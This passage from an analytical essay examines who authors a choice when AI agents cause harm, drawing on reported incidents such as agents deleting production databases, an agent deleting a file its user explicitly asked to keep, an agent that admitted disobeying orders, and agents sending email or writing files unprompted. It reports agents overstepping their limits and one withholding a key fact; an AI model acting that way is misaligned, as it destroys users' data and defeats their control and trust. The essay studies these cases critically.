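An agent's choice can also become the user's if the agent announces it and the user lets it go ahead. Grigorev read that his agent was about to use `terraform destroy` and could have stopped it but didn't, so the destruction was arguably his choice.

Silence can express approval only if the silent person notices what is about to happen, understands it and has a real chance to object. Grigorev met these conditions for the running of the command but not for the destruction of the course platform, because he thought the command would remove only duplicates. Similarly, Austin's man who shot his neighbor's donkey, mistaking it for his own, chose to shoot a donkey but not to shoot his neighbor's.

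Many users don't notice what an agent is doing. Fowler had left his computer when Operator bought the eggs, so his silence wasn't approval. A user who clicks "approve" for the fortieth time in an hour has done something more definite than Fowler, but may have given the command no more thought. *The Decision No One Authored*, a self-published paper, argues that people can have the power to override a decision, and remain answerable for it, without ever judging the question it depends on.

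In a survey by Mittal and colleagues, 73 experienced users considered more severe failures harder to notice. The survey didn't measure what users actually miss, but if these perceptions are right, a user's silence after a severe failure is weaker evidence of approval than silence after a minor one.

### Violations and ignored warnings

In the second run, Dana had decided to keep march.csv. The agent read her instruction correctly and deleted the file anyway. She had explicitly kept that choice for herself rather than delegating it, so the deletion wasn't her choice. This argument is stronger than the one about gaps because it doesn't depend on what she foresaw.

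If the agent had already broken the same order twice that week, a user who kept working with it would be accepting the risk of another breach. Someone could argue that he had accepted the breach itself, but he would no more have chosen it than a shopkeeper chooses to be robbed by a cashier he once caught stealing and kept on. Either man may be foolish and may deserve little sympathy. Lemkin was in roughly this position, since his agent had admitted to disobeying him before it ran the command on his database.

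A warning about a particular decision is different, because overruling it makes that decision the user's own. Grigorev's agent advised him to keep his two websites apart, and he overruled it, so the shared setup was entirely his choice. The warning didn't cover the later command that erased the course platform, so ignoring it did not make that loss his choice.

If Dana didn't choose the deletion in the second run, another person's decision may still have led to it. For example, a developer might have instructed the agent to clear large files first, which conflicted with Dana's decision. If the deletion came from a habit that emerged in training without anyone intending it, no person chose it, although the developer may still have to answer for it. Speaking about Summer Yue's inbox, the researcher Kate Crawford warned against "accountability laundering", in which companies excuse themselves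 by saying that the algorithm did it (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Saying that a choice was the agent's means that the user didn't make it, but doesn't excuse the company.

Experiments suggest that people split responsibility between the user and the developer. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated the human user lower on causality and blame when the story included a developer, while their judgments of the AI hardly changed. This may be a sensible way to divide blame, but it would be a poor way to decide whose choice it was, because whether Dana told the agent to keep march.csv doesn't depend on what a developer did.

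### Defaults the user never noticed

Developers' defaults can also give an agent powers its user never meant it to have. For example, Crane had a token for managing web domains, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's "path of least resistance" gave the token access to Crane's whole account.

A user who knows about a default and keeps it has chosen it. By his own account, Crane didn't know about this one, so he chose to create and store the token, but Railway chose how broad its permissions were.

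The same reasoning applies to Dana's fifth run. She had asked to keep march.csv, but the model no longer had her instruction and filled an apparent gap by deleting the file. Neither of them chose to delete a file that she had asked to keep. The developer who chose how the harness would summarize long conversations was making a decision about the general risk of losing instructions, without considering her file.

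### Misreadings and false beliefs

In the third and fourth runs, the agent put no other goal ahead of Dana's. It deleted March's export in the third run because it thought she had asked for that, and in the fourth because it thought she had a complete copy. It would have kept the file if it had read "before March" correctly in the third run or known about the missing rows in the fourth.

The deletion still wasn't her choice. If a customer orders a cake that says "Happy birthday, Jean" and the baker misreads the note and writes "Joan", the customer chose to have a name on the cake, but not that name. She can fairly complain that she didn't get what she asked for, but not that the baker overrode her, because he was acting on her order throughout.

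The answer changes if the mistake was Dana's. If she wrongly tells the agent that the backups are complete and instructs it to delete the originals, the choice is hers, though she didn't know the backups were incomplete. If the agent warns her that one copy is only half the size of the original and she tells it to go ahead, she has much less of an excuse.

If the agent sees the difference in size and says nothing, the order is still Dana's choice. But she has a serious complaint, because the agent withheld the one fact that would have changed her mind. Knowing whose choice it was doesn't fully explain what went wrong.

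### Regret after a good result

People can also regret their own choices. For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, such as planning a schedule or emailing a professor. The paper describes "delegation regret" as what users feel when an agent does a job well but takes a step they would not have authorized.

In the email task, all 20 students objected that the agent sent the message without showing it to them first. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish to be asked before the agent acted at 4.65 on average. The average was 2.40 when the agent checked whether coursework was ready to submit, although the researchers had designed that task to have higher stakes. The researchers suggest that the ratings differed because the email went to another person and couldn't be recalled. Students could verify the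 coursework check before relying on it.

The email is a weaker example of an agent overstepping than it first appears, because the task was to draft *and send* the message. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it, but wanted a pause because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." The students also rated the email task 3.70 for success, the lowest of the five, so some of their discomfort may have been about the result.

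Sending the email was therefore the students' own choice. They had not said whether they wanted to see the draft first, and this version of OpenClaw was built to send without a preview. Pochampally and colleagues accept that their main finding partly reflects that design. The scheduling task is a better example of an unauthorized step. OpenClaw wrote an extra file to the folder without mentioning it, which surprised eight of the students even though the schedule was useful.

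The averages are only rough, because the 20 participants were all students at one university and did the tasks in the same order. They are still good evidence that many users want a preview before an agent takes an irreversible action, even one they asked for.

Whether someone regrets or welcomes an outcome is a poor test of whether they chose it. If Dana turns out never to need the March figures, the second run does her no harm, and she may be pleased with the extra space. The agent still overrode her, so the result wasn't her choice even if she accepts it.

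### Grigorev and Crane

The founders of DataTalks.Club and PocketOS reacted differently to losing their databases. Grigorev, of DataTalks.Club, wrote in his post-mortem, "This incident was my fault". He blamed himself for letting an agent run Terraform commands, for relying on backups he had not fully tested, and for leaving the database too easy to delete. He now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

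Crane called his loss a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup-architecture failure. He later accepted part of the blame. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, he told a critic "We owned our mistake", referring to keeping a production key on a company computer. But he also compared himself to a driver who has paid for airbags and learns in a crash that the car has none.

Some of this difference is justified, because Grigorev took part in more of the choices that led to his loss. Both agents apparently believed that their commands would delete less than they did, but Grigorev had read his agent's plan and let it proceed. Crane had a rule against guessing in place, and the deletion took only nine seconds, which gave him no chance to object.

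Neither man's account of who is to blame settles who chose the destructive action. Grigorev blames himself for choosing to let an agent run commands that could destroy his platform, but he did not choose to destroy it. Railway chose to let a deletion through that route take effect immediately, but it did not choose to delete PocketOS's data.

### Whether the sorting already assigns blame

Other people described the PocketOS deletion in ways that matched where they placed the blame. Leib reports that Railway's chief executive told ABC News a "rogue customer AI" had received a fully permissioned token. The Irish technology news site TechCentral.ie agreed that Railway's design had contributed but blamed whoever gave an agent unsupervised access to live systems. Crane, a customer of both vendors, described broken safety rules, and Railway's post described an interpretation that had drifted.

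This pattern supports a serious objection to sorting failures before assigning authorship. Whether a failure counts as a badly filled gap or a misreading depends on what counts as a reasonable reading of the instruction. Someone who thinks Dana should have named the file will say that her request left a gap, while someone who thinks the agent should have been more careful will say that any sensible reader would have left March alone. Each has decided who was at fault and then chosen the category that fits. If investigators work this way, inferring authorship from the category only repeats their earlier verdict.

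Interpretation and blame have different standards. An interpreter asks what a competent reader with the same information would take the words to mean. Assigning blame requires knowing much more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites a psychological model by Malle and colleagues in which blame for unintended outcomes depends on what someone was obliged and able to prevent. An investigator can work out that "before March" excludes March without knowing anyone's obligations.

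The two standards can also give opposite results. If a manager gives a complicated order to an assistant who has been awake for twenty hours, and the assistant misreads it, most people would blame the manager even though the order's meaning was clear. When an instruction has a real gap, as Lieber's order for soup meat did, often nobody is at fault.

An investigator can check whether blame has influenced an interpretation of an instruction by showing the instruction and its context to people who don't know what the agent did or who complained. If most of them agree on what the instruction meant, their agreement can't come from a wish to blame either side.

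The reply works for clear wording, such as "before March" or "Keep march.csv", but less well when the meaning depends on how far the agent should have looked. The relevant context includes whatever the agent could readily have found, and what counts as "readily" depends partly on how much care we expect of it. Suppose Dana's calendar shows that she is presenting the March figures next week. The agent could have opened the calendar, but nothing in the task pointed to it. If the agent should have looked, a sensible reader would have ruled out March. If not, "old exports" could have included all six. The meaning of the phrase doesn't settle whether the agent should have looked, and people who already blame the agent will tend to expect more searching.

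A court that applies a penalty default, such as setting a missing quantity at zero, is deciding who should have spoken up, not just what the parties meant. An investigator who says Dana's request has a gap in order to teach her to name her files is also deciding who should have spoken up, and can't then use the gap as independent evidence that the choice was hers.

The objection is therefore right about some borderline cases, but it does not apply to what reached the model or what the agent believed, which are questions of fact. To limit the problem, the investigator can decide how much searching to expect of an agent before finding out what was lost. The rule might be, for instance, that an agent should check the project folder and anything the request mentions, but not the user's calendar. This is still a judgment about care, and other investigators may set a different rule. But the rule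 applies to every run in the same way, so nobody can adjust it afterward to blame a particular person. Under this rule, the gap in Dana's first run was real, and the choice of March was hers because she had delegated it, even if she wishes the agent had checked her calendar.
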